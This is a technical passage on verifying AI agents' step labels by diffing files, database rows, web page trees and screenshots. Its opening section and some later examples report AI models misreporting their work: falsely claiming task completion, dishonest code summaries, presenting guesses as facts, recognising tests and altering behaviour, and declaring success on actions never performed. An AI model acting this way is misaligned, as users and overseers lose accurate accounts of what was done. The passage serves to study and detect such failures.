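Laboratories' system cards, which describe a model's test results at release, partly support the objection that these failings belong to immature models and that better ones will report accurately. According to Digital Applied (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's card of June 2026, 4.6 percent of Claude Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, against 65.2 percent for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model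 received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those flags cover misbehaviour in general, so they are only indirect evidence about false reports.

The trend is real, but the same documents give reasons for caution. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic's June card also describes Mythos 5 skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts during everyday internal use. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

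Test results may also make a model look better than it is if it recognises tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Anthropic has said little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse.

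An agent's false account of its work can be persuasive. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an early look at Fable 5.2, a model released in November. The author skimmed runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first suspected bugs in the grader, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded fine. But the numbers in the code differed materially from the ones the model had described. The author calls the work very tentative and estimates that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

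Even an honest agent's labels need checking, because the agent can be wrong about what happened. If it clicks "Save", sees the dialog close and never looks in the folder, it can truthfully report only that the dialog closed. A stronger model might list the folder before writing the label. That would make the label more likely to be true and add the listing to the log, where a checker can read it without relying on the agent's word.

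## Comparing files and databases before and after

To tell which files in Documents are new after the agent clicks "Save", a checker needs a listing from before the click, another from after it, and a rule for matching the two.

### Matching two file listings

For every file inside the observation boundary, the recording software notes the path, the size, the time of the last modification and a content hash. A content hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's bytes. Exact copies have the same hash, while files that differ by even one byte almost certainly have different ones. The comparison then has three steps:

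1. Match entries by path. If a path appears in both listings and the hashes are equal, the file is unchanged, whatever its modification time. If the hashes differ, the file was edited.
2. Collect the paths that appear in only one listing. A path found only in the earlier listing is a possible deletion, and one found only in the later listing is a possible creation.
3. Compare hashes among these leftovers. If a possible deletion and a possible creation have the same hash, treat them as one renamed or moved file. The rest are real deletions and creations.

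In the invented example below, the last item in each entry is a shortened hash.

| Path in Documents | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes.txt | 2 KB, 09:10, a41f | 2 KB, 10:03, a41f | Unchanged |
| budget.xlsx | 31 KB, 09:40, 7c02 | 33 KB, 10:03, d9e8 | Edited |
| prices.csv | 4 KB, 08:15, c3b5 | absent | Renamed to prices-old.csv |
| prices-old.csv | absent | 4 KB, 08:15, c3b5 | Renamed from prices.csv |
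| todo.txt | 1 KB, 08:20, 58aa | absent | Deleted |
| invoice-march.pdf | absent | 84 KB, 10:04, e510 | Created |

Hashing requires reading every byte, so many tools skip files whose size and modification time have not changed. This misses an edit that keeps the length, such as changing 480 to 840, if the program also restores the old time. Matching hashes to detect renamed files can fail too. If an agent renames and edits a file in the same step, the change looks like a deletion and a creation. All empty files have the same hash, so the hash can't show which old file became which new one.

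### Saving through a temporary file

When a user saves report.txt, many editors write the new text to a temporary file and then rename that file to report.txt, replacing the old version. If the computer crashes before the rename, the old version is still intact. Matching files by path correctly identifies the save as a change to report.txt, because that path appears in both listings with different hashes.

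A diff can misreport an ordinary save if it doesn't match files by path first. Some editors save by writing the new text to a temporary file and renaming it over the original. A file keeps its internal filesystem number when it is renamed, so the saved report has the temporary file's number, and a diff that matches files by number lists a deletion and a creation. Some editors also keep the old version as a backup called report.txt~. A diff that looks for equal hashes before equal paths matches the old report to this backup and reports that the agent renamed the report and created a new one. A snapshot taken during the save may also catch the temporary file. In all of these cases the label "Updated the report" is true, but a naive diff makes it look false.

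Another approach is to record changes as they happen and work out their net effect afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a Linux filesystem for coding agents that works this way. It keeps an agent's changes apart from the user's real files until the user accepts them. When a command creates, deletes or renames a file, or opens one to change it, YoloFS adds a record to a journal. By default it also adds a marker after each command, so the records between two markers belong to one command. A separate program replays the journal, works out what each path now contains, and compares the result with the original files.

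The paper illustrates this with a folder called "a" that holds files x, y and z. A series of operations empties x, writes new text into it, deletes y, renames x to y, creates a folder "c", and moves "a" into it under the name "b". In the net result, the folder has been moved and renamed, x is gone, and y has new contents. If x had been an editor's temporary file that did not exist beforehand, the result would show only the folder's move and an edit to y, and the edit is how the user would describe a save.

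A list of net changes for each command is close to what a checker of step labels needs. Zhong and colleagues tested agents on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. With YoloFS, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, the agents took the changes to be part of the task.

YoloFS covers only programs that run on top of it. If the user had opened the invoicing program outside it, a click on "Save" would leave no record in the journal. YoloFS also holds changes back until the user accepts them. Until then, the label "Saved the March invoice to Documents" is true only of the disk as the agent sees it, not as the user sees it.

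### Matching database rows

A database is usually stored as one large file or a few files, so a file diff can show that the database changed but not which records changed. The diff can also miss a change, because some databases write recent changes to a separate log file first and leave the main file as it was. A checker should therefore compare the contents of the tables.

The equivalent of a path is the primary key, a value that identifies one row, such as an invoice number. Pysklo and colleagues copy every table in their replicas before and after a run. For a table $T$, they define

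$$\text{Inserts} = T_{\text{after}} \setminus T_{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{Deletes} = T_{\text{before}} \setminus T_{\text{after}},$$

$$\text{Updates} = \{(e, e') : e.\text{pk} = e'.\text{pk} \ \text{and}\ e \neq e'\}.$$

Here $e$ is a row before the run, $e'$ is a row after it, and pk is the primary key. The backslash means the rows in the first table that are not in the second.

These definitions overlap if taken literally. The backslash compares whole rows, so an updated row appears among the inserts in its new form and among the deletes in its old form, as well as among the updates. To count each change once, a checker has to remove from the inserts and deletes any row whose key is in both tables. The next example shows this for the invoicing program's table of invoices.

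| Key | Before | After | In after ∖ before? | In before ∖ after? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | February, sent, €310 | February, sent, €310 | No | No | Unchanged |
| 205 | March, draft, €480 | March, exported, €480 | Yes | Yes | Updated |
| 206 | April, draft, €95 | absent | No | Yes | Deleted |
| 207 | absent | May, draft, €120 | Yes | No | Inserted |

Row 205 supports the claim that the program exported the March invoice, though it does not show where the file went. Row 206 records a deletion that appears in neither of the run's labels.

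Matching records by key has the same weakness as matching files by path. If a program edits a record by deleting it and inserting a corrected copy under a new key, the diff shows a deletion and an insertion. The checker has to compare the other fields to see that the two changes are one edit.

A missing row can also show that a reported success was false. Pysklo and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to organise research files in a hub, a type of shared collection in the file-storage service Box. Without documentation, the model tried a different Box feature, got empty replies, and reported success. It never sent the request that creates a hub, so a diff of the tables would have shown no new hub.

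### Checking the saved invoice

In the invoice run, suppose the diff of Documents shows one new file, invoice-march.pdf. This supports the label's claims about what the step did and where. The checker still has to check whether the file is the right invoice and has the right contents.

The file may be empty, because programs often create a file before writing its contents. An export that fails in between leaves a file with the right name but a size of zero bytes, and the diff lists it as a creation like any other. If the program had finished by the later snapshot, the zero size is enough to show that the file doesn't contain an invoice and the label is wrong.

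An error is harder to detect when a file has March's name but contains February's invoice. The path is right, the size is plausible and the hash is new. Comparing the hash with that of an earlier export of February's invoice may not help, because a PDF often contains its creation time, which makes the two exports differ. The checker has to open the file, extract the invoice number and total, and compare them with the program's table. If the file contains invoice 204 for €310, but the table lists March's invoice as number 205 for €480, the label is false. The file diff is still useful for identifying which file to open.

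The Documents folder may also be synced, meaning that a service copies its contents between the user's computers and the service's own servers. Some of these services list a file before downloading it, so the snapshot can include the name and size of a file whose contents are not yet on the computer. The checker then cannot compute a hash without triggering a download. Sync software can also make its own changes, such as adding "invoice-march 2.pdf" after a conflict between two computers. A check that expects exactly one new file would then fail even though the agent saved the invoice correctly.

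### Noise and normalisation

Many differences between two snapshots of a computer in ordinary use are unrelated to the label. The browser rewrites its cache, programs update the time a file was last opened, and a database gives each new row an unpredictable identifier. Normalisation means removing or standardising these details in both snapshots before comparing them.

Pysklo and colleagues use an ignore list for this purpose. It can include automatically generated identifiers and update times. Ignoring a new message's own identifier is safe, but the message also contains its channel's identifier, so a rule that ignored all identifiers would accept a message in the wrong channel. Similarly, a rule that ignored all times would accept a meeting on the wrong day.

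Sync software made a correct result look wrong in *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026). In this system, a model writes a checking program for each task. The system then compares agents' final files with a known good result to find errors that the program misses. One task was to reproduce a tree of folders without the files in it, adding a placeholder file to each empty folder. An agent eventually did this correctly, but the sync software then added a duplicate folder called "complex_structure 2" to the working copy. The system treated the duplicate as the agent's error, added a check against it, and used 15 more rounds and 3.36 million tokens trying to satisfy the new check. The researchers excluded these rounds from their results.

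Discarding every unexpected item would have prevented this, but it would also have hidden the agent's errors. In a separate run of the same task, the comparison showed both another duplicate folder from the sync software and eleven placeholder files that the agent should not have created. For a later test, the researchers used a narrower rule, which removes a file with "2" added to its name only if it is byte-for-byte identical to the original. Even this rule would hide a duplicate that the agent had made.

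That later test gives some idea of how often such checks err. It covered 122 different sets of files that agents had produced. The model-written checkers agreed with an existing benchmark's hand-written checkers on 113 of them, wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected six. The researchers had kept only the result that the checker rated highest in each round, so the sets were not a random sample.

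In one of the wrong acceptances, the checker was too lenient about exact text and the newline at the end of a file. Those details mattered because the task called for copies that were exact except for capitalization. For a label such as "Saved my shopping list", a missing newline would not matter. The differences a checker can safely ignore depend on the claim, so a single set of rules for all labels is likely to be too strict for some and too loose for others.

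Hashes are too strict for comparing images. If a program saves the same picture twice with different lossless compression settings, the two files can have different hashes even though every pixel is identical. To check the step label "Copied the logo to the Marketing folder", it makes sense to decode both images and compare the pixels if the hashes differ.

Pixel comparisons often allow small differences in colour, and this allowance can hide real changes. *RecreationWorld* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by having them rebuild a running application. While rebuilding an Android step counter, GPT-6 Astra compared screenshots of its version with the original. It counted two pixels as matching if each of their three colour values differed by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the panel that summarised the day's steps, 98.66 percent of pixels matched, although part of the panel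 was off vertically by three pixels and one label was in the wrong place. After a correction, the figure was 99.85 percent. A checker that accepted anything above 98 percent would have passed both versions.

### What the snapshots cover

Careful matching does not help if the change happened outside what was being observed. For example, programmers often use Git, which tracks versions of a project's files, to see what an agent changed. Git does not track files outside the project's folder, or files inside it that the project's settings exclude.

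An experiment in *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) shows how much such an omission can matter. Graviet and Shah studied whether a new agent can continue from where another stopped. For one task, they deliberately put part of the progress in a database outside the project's folder, saved the state partway through, and had new agents continue from three different starting points. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and had 200,000 tokens to finish.

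| Starting point | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The original state, with no progress | 0 of 5 |
| The original state plus the Git diff | 0 of 5 |
| A full snapshot of the machine | 4 of 5 |

The Git diff did not include the database, which the task's final check required. In the one failure from a full snapshot, the database was included, but the agent declared the task complete without applying a remaining update to it.

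If an agent had filled that database in a step labeled "Loaded the stock records", a checker with only the Git diff would have to mark the label "undetermined".

Graviet and Shah also tested a task whose progress was stored mostly in the project's files. For that task, a Git diff or a replay of the earlier commands was enough in all four cases. Their database task had only five runs per starting point, and one of the two researchers works for Daytona, the company whose snapshots they tested. The experiment is good evidence that omitting a database can determine the outcome, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

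Agents sometimes change files outside the project they are working on. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of coding agents that misused files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42 percent of these, the harm reached beyond the project's folder, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Snapshots of the project folder alone would have missed the harm outside it. People are more likely to publish dramatic cases, so the share of such harm may be lower in everyday use.

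What a checker can observe also depends on the kind of system. Li and colleagues list what their checkers could observe in each of five environments, along with the main difficulty.

| Environment | What the checker can observe | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Paths, contents, folder structure and some metadata | Backup paths and duplicates need cautious filtering |
| PostgreSQL, a database system | Table structure and rows | Snapshots include some kinds of object and some large tables only in part |
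| Web browser, controlled through Playwright | A record of the agent's calls and selected signs of the browser's state | Some tasks have no independent correct answer or no visible end state |
| Notion, an application for shared notes | Pages, blocks, databases and rows | Linked views and changes of format can obscure or alter the recorded state |
| GitHub, a site for code projects | Project files and some of the state of issues, pull requests and history | Limits of the tools and the test setup prevented broad testing |

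Even for PostgreSQL, the snapshots did not adequately represent the conditions for success in 3 of 21 tasks, so the system could not build a usable checker for those tasks. For the other 18, its checkers gave the same result as the benchmark's own on 115 of 120 test states.

### Comparing final databases over 507 workflows

Coverage is much easier to achieve in a simulation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind VeriEvolve) introduces ThinkingBox, a simulated workplace with 507 workflows from online retail, travel booking, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. In a typical workflow, a customer played by a language model asks for a refund on part of an order. The agent has to ask for missing details, follow the company's policy and change the right records.

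Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same databases. When the conversation ends, the software extracts the differences between the starting and final states and runs checks written for that workflow. An attempt passes only if all the checks pass, so a missing, wrong or extra change fails it. In 30 workflows, the checks also cover the agent's final reply. The order of the agent's actions does not matter as long as the final records are correct.

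The databases are tiny, with 72 to 231 rows for each of the five businesses, and no one else is using them. A real company's database may have millions of rows, with staff making changes all day. A checker there would usually have to query only a few relevant tables, and could miss an extra change in the others.

Each model attempted each workflow 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, at 66.5 percent of attempts. It passed all 20 attempts on 47.5 percent of workflows, so it passed about 36 percent of attempts on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, passed at least once on 89 percent of workflows but passed all 20 attempts on 11 percent. Because the same agent can complete a task in one run and fail at it in the next, a diff that confirmed a label in one run doesn't confirm the same label in a later run.

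Li and colleagues also sorted the failed attempts of 14 models by their most prominent fault. On average, 80 percent were failures to recover from a tool's error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, and some agents carried on as if the action had worked. These failures could often be found in a log of the tools' replies. In another 10 percent, the tool returned no error but the agent made a wrong change, such as updating the wrong record or setting the wrong status. The replies can look normal in these cases, so the checker has to compare the rows to find the mistake. Such changes accounted for 1.9 percent of failures for GPT-6 Astra and 27.8 percent for the older o3-pro. The true shares of wrong changes may be higher, because each failed attempt went into only one category, and an attempt with both a failed search and a wrong update could have been counted in the larger group.

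## Comparing web pages and interface trees

The second label in the invoice run, "Emailed the invoice to the accountant", describes a change in the mail provider's databases, which the checker cannot read. But the webmail page is open in the user's browser, so the recording software can copy its contents before and after the click on "Send".

### The DOM and the accessibility tree

A browser turns a page's markup into a tree of objects called the Document Object Model, or DOM. According to the *Accessibility tree* entry in MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers, the DOM has an object for every element, attribute and piece of text. The browser uses the DOM to build a second tree, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and other assistive software. The accessibility tree describes each item by its name, description, role and state. In an example from the Scottish Government's *Document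 Object Model and the Accessibility Tree*, a comment button has the role "button", the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable".

The accessibility tree omits details that matter only for visual display, so its diffs are shorter and easier to read. But its quality depends on the site's markup, and *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that many production sites do not fully meet accessibility guidelines. If a developer builds an on/off switch from a plain box and gives it no role or state, switching it on may change its colour without changing the accessibility tree.

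The DOM holds a page's text and attributes but not the resulting appearance, which is why *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a paper on pages that change just before an agent clicks, measures styles and positions separately. For example, a page can load with the words "Message sent" already in it but hidden by a style rule. A search of the DOM would then find the words before the agent had clicked anything. The accessibility tree normally leaves out hidden elements.

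Even visible text can differ from the text in the DOM. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent and the faults that came up when it ran on live sites. Some sites store digits as rarely used characters that only the site's own font draws as digits. On one site, these characters made up 3.5 percent of a line, but they encoded the value the agent needed.

### Two ways to record a change

One method is to write the tree out as text (serialise it) before and after the step and compare the two texts. *Diffing*, from the documentation for the command-line tool agent-browser, shows this for accessibility trees. In its sample output, a "Submit" button appears once as removed and once as added, and the added line ends in "[disabled]". Each new snapshot becomes the baseline for the next comparison, which suits a log with one label per step. The documentation's example of checking an agent's action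 records only interactive elements, which works for a filled-in field but would probably miss a "Message sent" notice, because the notice contains nothing to click.

The other method is to log changes as they happen. The W3C's DOM4 standard (2015) added a browser feature for this, the MutationObserver. As MDN's *MutationObserver* explains, a script chooses a part of the page and the kinds of change to watch, and the browser passes it a record of each matching change. Each record identifies the affected node and has one of three types, listed in Microsoft's reference: a changed attribute, changed text, or added or removed child nodes. The records arrive in groups, so a recorder should collect any waiting records before it stops, or it may lose the last few changes of the step.

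A log can record changes that two snapshots miss. If "Message sent" appears for three seconds and the second snapshot is taken after five, neither snapshot will contain it. *WebRISE* (2026), a test of web pages written by AI models, uses both kinds of record. Some of its conditions must hold at some point during the interaction, such as a loading indicator being visible, and others must hold at the end, such as a filter being selected. If several elements fit a description and the evidence is not enough to tell them apart, the verdict is "uncertain", which does not count as a pass.

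This evaluator, which also uses screenshots, agreed with the majority of human judges on 84 percent of 300 samples, while two humans agreed with each other on 88 percent. It caught 16 of 25 faults that the researchers had planted in how pages update their state. A looser method that checks only expected results caught 8.

### Matching nodes between trees

Unlike files and database rows, which have paths and keys, many page elements have no lasting identifier. *WebOperator* (2025) is an agent that sometimes returns to an earlier page and must check whether it has changed. The agent looks for the element it is about to use, by the identifier it recorded earlier, and compares the surrounding elements, because requiring identical trees would fail on most live pages.

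Without identifiers, a program has to match nodes by resemblance. The method in *SFTM* (2020) works in three steps:

1. It scores possible pairs of old and new nodes by the similarity of their labels. As *Erratum* (2021), which applies the method to broken automation scripts, points out, a common word such as "div" adds very little to a score.
2. It adjusts the scores using each node's place in the tree.
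3. It chooses the best overall set of matches. An old node with no partner counts as a deletion, and a new node with no partner counts as an insertion.

Many such methods have trouble when nodes change order. *Design of Automatically Adaptable Web Wrappers* (2011) lists the inability to match reordered nodes as an important limitation of algorithms based on tree matching. With such an algorithm, sorting an inbox by sender can look like many deletions and insertions.

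Pages that redraw themselves produce large diffs for a similar reason. If an inbox lists 50 messages and the page redraws the whole list when a new one arrives at the top, the mutation log contains 50 removed rows and 51 added ones. Comparing the two trees position by position is hardly better. It gives 50 edited rows and one new row, because every message has moved down a place. Matching rows by sender, subject and time reduces the diff to the one new message. This requires first removing identifiers that the page or the recording tool regenerates on each redraw, as with the noise in file and database diffs.

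### Clicking Send in webmail

In the invoice run, the accessibility trees from just before and just after the click might differ as follows.

| Item in the tree | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dialog "New message" | present | absent |
| Text box "To" | accounts@hartley.example | absent |
| Text box "Subject" | March invoice | absent |
| Attachment | invoice-march.pdf, 84 KB | absent |
| Button "Send" | present | absent |
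| Status notice | absent | "Message sent" |
| Link "Inbox" | present | present |

The "before" column shows the address and attachment that were in the form when the agent clicked, so a checker who knows the accountant's address could spot a wrong recipient. The attachment's name and size match the file in Documents, but the tree doesn't include its contents. The closed dialog is weak evidence that the message was sent, since discarding a draft also closes it.

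The notice is the only line that directly concerns the claimed effect, and the page may have displayed it before the server answered. Developers call this an optimistic update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes optimistic updates in chat programs, which show a sent message immediately, before the server responds, and remove it if the server returns an error.

React, a widely used library for building web pages, has a built-in function for such updates, documented in *useOptimistic*. The page shows the new value at once and sends the request. If the request succeeds, the page normally switches to the value the server returned, which may differ from the one it was showing. If the request fails, the page goes back to the old value. In one of the documented examples, deleting the item "Deploy to production" from a list always fails, and the item reappears after a second,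 when the simulated server refuses the request. An error message is optional, so on some pages the reversal would be easy to miss.

The delay can be longer than a second. *Cognibit* (2026) describes a territory-capture game built on a service that takes three to five seconds to pass a change from one device to another. The game shows a capture immediately and, if saving it fails, makes up to three attempts with growing pauses before it notifies the player. Two players who claim the same zone at the same moment could both see it as theirs for a while.

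A snapshot from this interval looks the same whether the server is about to accept the change or refuse it. For the email label, the diff therefore supports "the page reported the message as sent" but doesn't show whether the message was sent. Running the mutation log for longer would catch a reversal. Some pages also mark unconfirmed items, as React's to-do example does with "(Adding...)", and a checker that finds such a mark should wait until it disappears.

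### Changes that page diffs miss

An embedded frame is a separate document inside the page, with its own DOM. Han's agent compares a brief summary of the page before and after each action: its address, title, number of nodes, text length, scroll position and which element has the keyboard focus. The first version summarised only the main document, so when a click inside a frame worked, the agent received the message "no detectable change" and abandoned the action. Han then added the frame's own summary and stopped counting focus moving into a frame as a change, because that happens on every click there. Such a summary also misses edits that keep the text the same length. Han found this with pop-up chart values and added a hash of the text for such cases.

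Shadow trees are private subtrees that developers use to build self-contained components. According to a W3C draft from 2015, a shadow tree belongs to an element on the page without being among its children, and an ordinary search by identifier never returns anything inside it. An observer on the main document does not report changes inside a shadow tree either. If the developer has left the tree open, a recording script can find it and attach another observer, but the script cannot do this for a closed tree. The browser's accessibility tree generally still includes a closed tree's text, because screen readers need it.

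Some pages draw their content as pixels on a canvas, a single element that stays the same in the DOM whatever the page draws on it. Bird Eats Bug, a tool for recording faults in websites, gives Google Maps and Figma as examples of content it cannot record for this reason. A label such as "Moved the logo to the left" in a design program therefore has to be checked another way, such as by comparing screenshots. Native dropdown menus, dialogs and other browser tabs are also outside the DOM, according to BrowserStack's documentation for a similar recorder.

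Long lists are a problem because many pages keep only the visible rows in the DOM. When the agent scrolls down, rows disappear from the tree even though nobody has deleted anything. A message missing from the visible part of the Sent folder may also just be further down. A checker can't always wait for the page to finish loading, either. agent-browser can wait until network traffic stops, but according to its documentation, traffic may never stop on pages that keep checking for updates. Webmail pages often do this.

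Form fields are perhaps the easiest gap to overlook. In HTML, the "value" attribute in the markup gives only a field's default. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, part of the current HTML standard, explains that the browser stores what the user types in a separate internal value and then ignores the default. A copy of the markup can therefore show an empty "To" field after the agent has typed the address. A MutationObserver does not record the typing, and Dynatrace, whose software records website sessions, warns that it misses internal values set by a page's script.

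The remedy is to read each field's current value directly, as Han's agent does after filling in a box. Comparing keystrokes instead can also mislead. Under the standard, if a user types "three" into a field that accepts only numbers, the field's value does not change, so the log can contain the word while the form has nothing to submit.

### The page and the stored data

Some labels, such as "Sorted the inbox by date" and "Opened the accountant's last message", describe the page itself, so a good diff can show whether they are true. "Changed the task's priority to medium" describes a stored record, and the page shows a copy of that record that may be out of date or wrong.

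*LiveUIBench* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often checks of what an application displayed disagreed with checks of the calls to the underlying service and the resulting changes. AI models built small applications on top of simulated services, such as a to-do list and a mail account, and then used them to carry out users' requests.

| | Service checks passed | Service checks failed |
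|---|---|---|
| Display checks passed | 2,903 | 1,351 |
| Display checks failed | 2,305 | 3,626 |

Of the episodes that looked right on the screen, 32 percent failed the service checks. Of those that passed the service checks, 44 percent looked wrong on the screen. A checker that relied on the page alone would have accepted the first set of failures and rejected the second. These rates are probably much higher than they would be for an established webmail site, because models generated the applications for the test. The table leaves out 10,606 records that contained errors instead of results.

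In one episode, the user asked for a task about a wetland sensor to have medium priority. The application acknowledged the update and displayed "Normal". Separate reads of the stored record returned low priority after the change, after a refresh and after reopening the application. The checks on the display and on what survived reopening both passed while the record was wrong, although reloading a page is a sensible way to clear an optimistic update.

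A stronger check tests the postcondition through a route that does not depend on the page's display or on the reply to the action. Cua's *Verify a desktop action*, a guide for developers who use its desktop automation software, gives an example. A small program on the same computer serves a page with one text box and has a separate address, /state, that reports what the page has received. The test captures the screen, types a random value such as cua-2ca7d7cc81, and presses a key to submit it. It then queries /state repeatedly and captures the screen again only after that exact value appears.

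The random value also helps with attribution. A page could already contain "March invoice" from an earlier attempt, but it is very unlikely to contain a string the test has just generated.

The example also covers the case in which the typing reaches the computer but the reply gets lost. The test then checks /state instead of typing the value again, because retyping might submit it twice. If the value is there, the action worked, and if not, the run fails without a second attempt.

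Cua could add the /state address because it wrote the page. A webmail provider offers no such address for its compose window, and even if it did, its response would show only that the page had received the text, not that the server had accepted the message.

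## Comparing screenshots before and after

The invoicing program in the March run is a desktop application, so it has no DOM to copy, and its accessibility tree may be missing or poor. But a recorder can take a screenshot of any program that draws on the screen. To compare the screenshots before and after the click on "Save", a checker can use ordinary code to find the pixels that changed, then prompt a vision-language model (a model that accepts images as well as text) to describe the change.

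### Finding the changed pixels

Pixel differencing subtracts one screenshot from the other. If $G_1(x,y)$ and $G_2(x,y)$ are the brightness of the same pixel before and after the action, the pixel counts as changed when

$$|G_2(x,y) - G_1(x,y)| > \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold that removes tiny variations. Even a small change on the screen can produce hundreds of such pixels, so the code has to group them. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* gives a full procedure:

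1. Convert both screenshots to greyscale, subtract them and mark the changed pixels.
2. Draw a box around each connected patch of marked pixels. Discard boxes of two pixels or less and any that lie wholly within the status bar at the top of the screen. Widen the rest by five pixels on each side.
3. Merge two boxes if they nearly touch and changed pixels fill enough of the combined area. Repeat until no pair qualifies.
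4. Number the boxes and draw the same ones on both screenshots.

Each shortcut can hide a real change. In greyscale, a status light that turns from red to an equally bright green looks the same, and discarding the status bar to ignore the clock also removes any warning that appears beside it. Scrolling causes the opposite problem, because when a page moves up by one line, nearly every line of text counts as changed although the document is the same.

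The paper's worked example is a click at (519, 232) that was meant to sort Chrome's browsing history by date. The code found five changed areas, and a model then described them.

| Area | Change | Model's classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mouse pointer moved away | Relevant |
| 2 | The address went from chrome://history/grouped to chrome://history | Relevant |
| 3 | The selected view went from "By group" to "By date" | Relevant |
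| 4 | "No results" became "Your browsing history appears here" | Relevant |
| 5 | The clock advanced | Noise |

The pointer's movement is unrelated to sorting, but keeping it did no harm because the final judgement relied on areas 2 to 4.

### How well models name a change

Without such boxes, models miss many changes. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify the difference between two screenshots of a web page. Each change altered one style property, such as the weight of a font or the position of a button, or one piece of text. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 40.7 percent of 3,900 changes. No model reached 23 percent on the hardest third.

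The number of pixels that changed did not predict whether a model would detect the change. Models often detected a row of text that had shifted sideways, but rarely detected a change in line spacing. The result for altered text is probably the most relevant to step labels, since many of the other changes are too slight for any label to mention. The best model detected 70.3 percent of the text alterations.

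A pixel comparison with no threshold would have flagged all 3,900 of those pairs, because the researchers kept only pairs whose pixels differed. Code is therefore better than a model at detecting a change, but a model is still needed to describe what changed.

Models also reported changes that had not happened. On 500 pairs of identical pages, GLM-4.6V-Flash reported a difference in 24.2 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. A checker can prevent most of these errors by not asking the model when the pixel difference is empty. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026), another test of subtle differences between images, found that humans succeed at comparisons that models struggle with. It gives a button becoming enabled as an example that matters for computer use.

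### Different states behind the same pixels

The main limit of screenshots is that different states can look identical, which better vision would not fix. *StateAct* illustrates this with a spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240. The cell may contain the typed number 1240 or the formula =SUM(B2:B6). The label "Added a formula for the total" would be true only if the cell contains the formula.

In general, let $f$ be the process that draws a state on the screen. Suppose a label is true in state $s_1$ and false in state $s_2$, but

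$$f(s_1) = f(s_2).$$

If a step label is true in one case and false in another, but the screenshots are the same in both, a checker that sees only the screen must return the same verdict for both. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of the cases, however good the checker's model is, so the only safe verdict is "undetermined".

The two states may look the same in one view but different in another. Clicking the cell would show its formula in the bar above the sheet. An agent that is still running can click it, but a checker working from last week's log has only the screenshots the recorder took.

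For labels about appearance, such as "Made the chart title larger", *StateAct* treats the rendered screen as the right evidence and the program's data as no help. That may go slightly too far, since a file can record the title's font size, but the file won't show whether the larger title now overlaps the chart.

An unsaved edit is perhaps the most common hard case. When an agent corrects a figure in a document, the new figure appears on the screen whether or not the agent has saved the file. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026), which tests how well models understand changes on desktop screens, notes that the saved and unsaved versions may differ by a single character in the title bar. The March invoice presents a similar problem, because the export dialog closes whether the agent clicks "Save" or "Cancel".

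A change below the visible area may not show up in the screenshots. If an agent's script deletes row 214 of a spreadsheet while the window shows rows 1 to 40, the two screenshots can be identical. ProBench counts a click as invalid if the screens before and after it match, so it would mislabel any valid click whose effect is entirely off screen.

Moving a text cursor changes only a few pixels. In one run from *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, an agent had to turn the "2" in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked beside the "2", and a thin text cursor correctly appeared there. The model that judged each step reported no visible change and labeled the click a failure. The agent clicked the same spot three more times, got the same judgement each time, and never finished the task. A text cursor also blinks, so a screenshot taken at the wrong moment might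 not show it.

### Evidence-First Reflection

Many agents include a reflector, a model call that evaluates each action before the agent chooses the next one. A conventional reflector receives the intended action and the screenshots from before and after it, and determines in one pass whether the action worked. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* replaces this with Evidence-First Reflection (EFR), which splits the work into two stages.

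In the first stage, the model receives the two screenshots, marked with numbered boxes and a blue circle where the click landed. It describes the change in each box and classifies it as relevant or as noise. The software then redraws the screenshots without the noise boxes. In the second stage, the model receives the cleaned screenshots, the descriptions and the intended action, and judges whether the action succeeded.

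The first stage gets "click at (519, 232)" rather than "click 'By date' to sort the history". This is meant to reduce intention bias, the tendency of a model that knows what should have happened to report that it did. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) documented a closely related problem called agreement bias. Models that judged agents' runs approved flawed behaviour so readily that some caught only half of the failures, and more than 28 different prompt designs did not remove the bias. The paper's remedy also has two steps, but in a different order. The model describes what success would look like before it sees the run, then judges the run against that description. This method caught up to 25 percentage points more of the failures.

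EFR only partly hides the agent's intention. If the blue circle is on a button marked "Save", the model can guess what the agent was trying to do. The first-stage prompt also describes the action as the user's "intended operation", although the software fills in only the action's type and coordinates.

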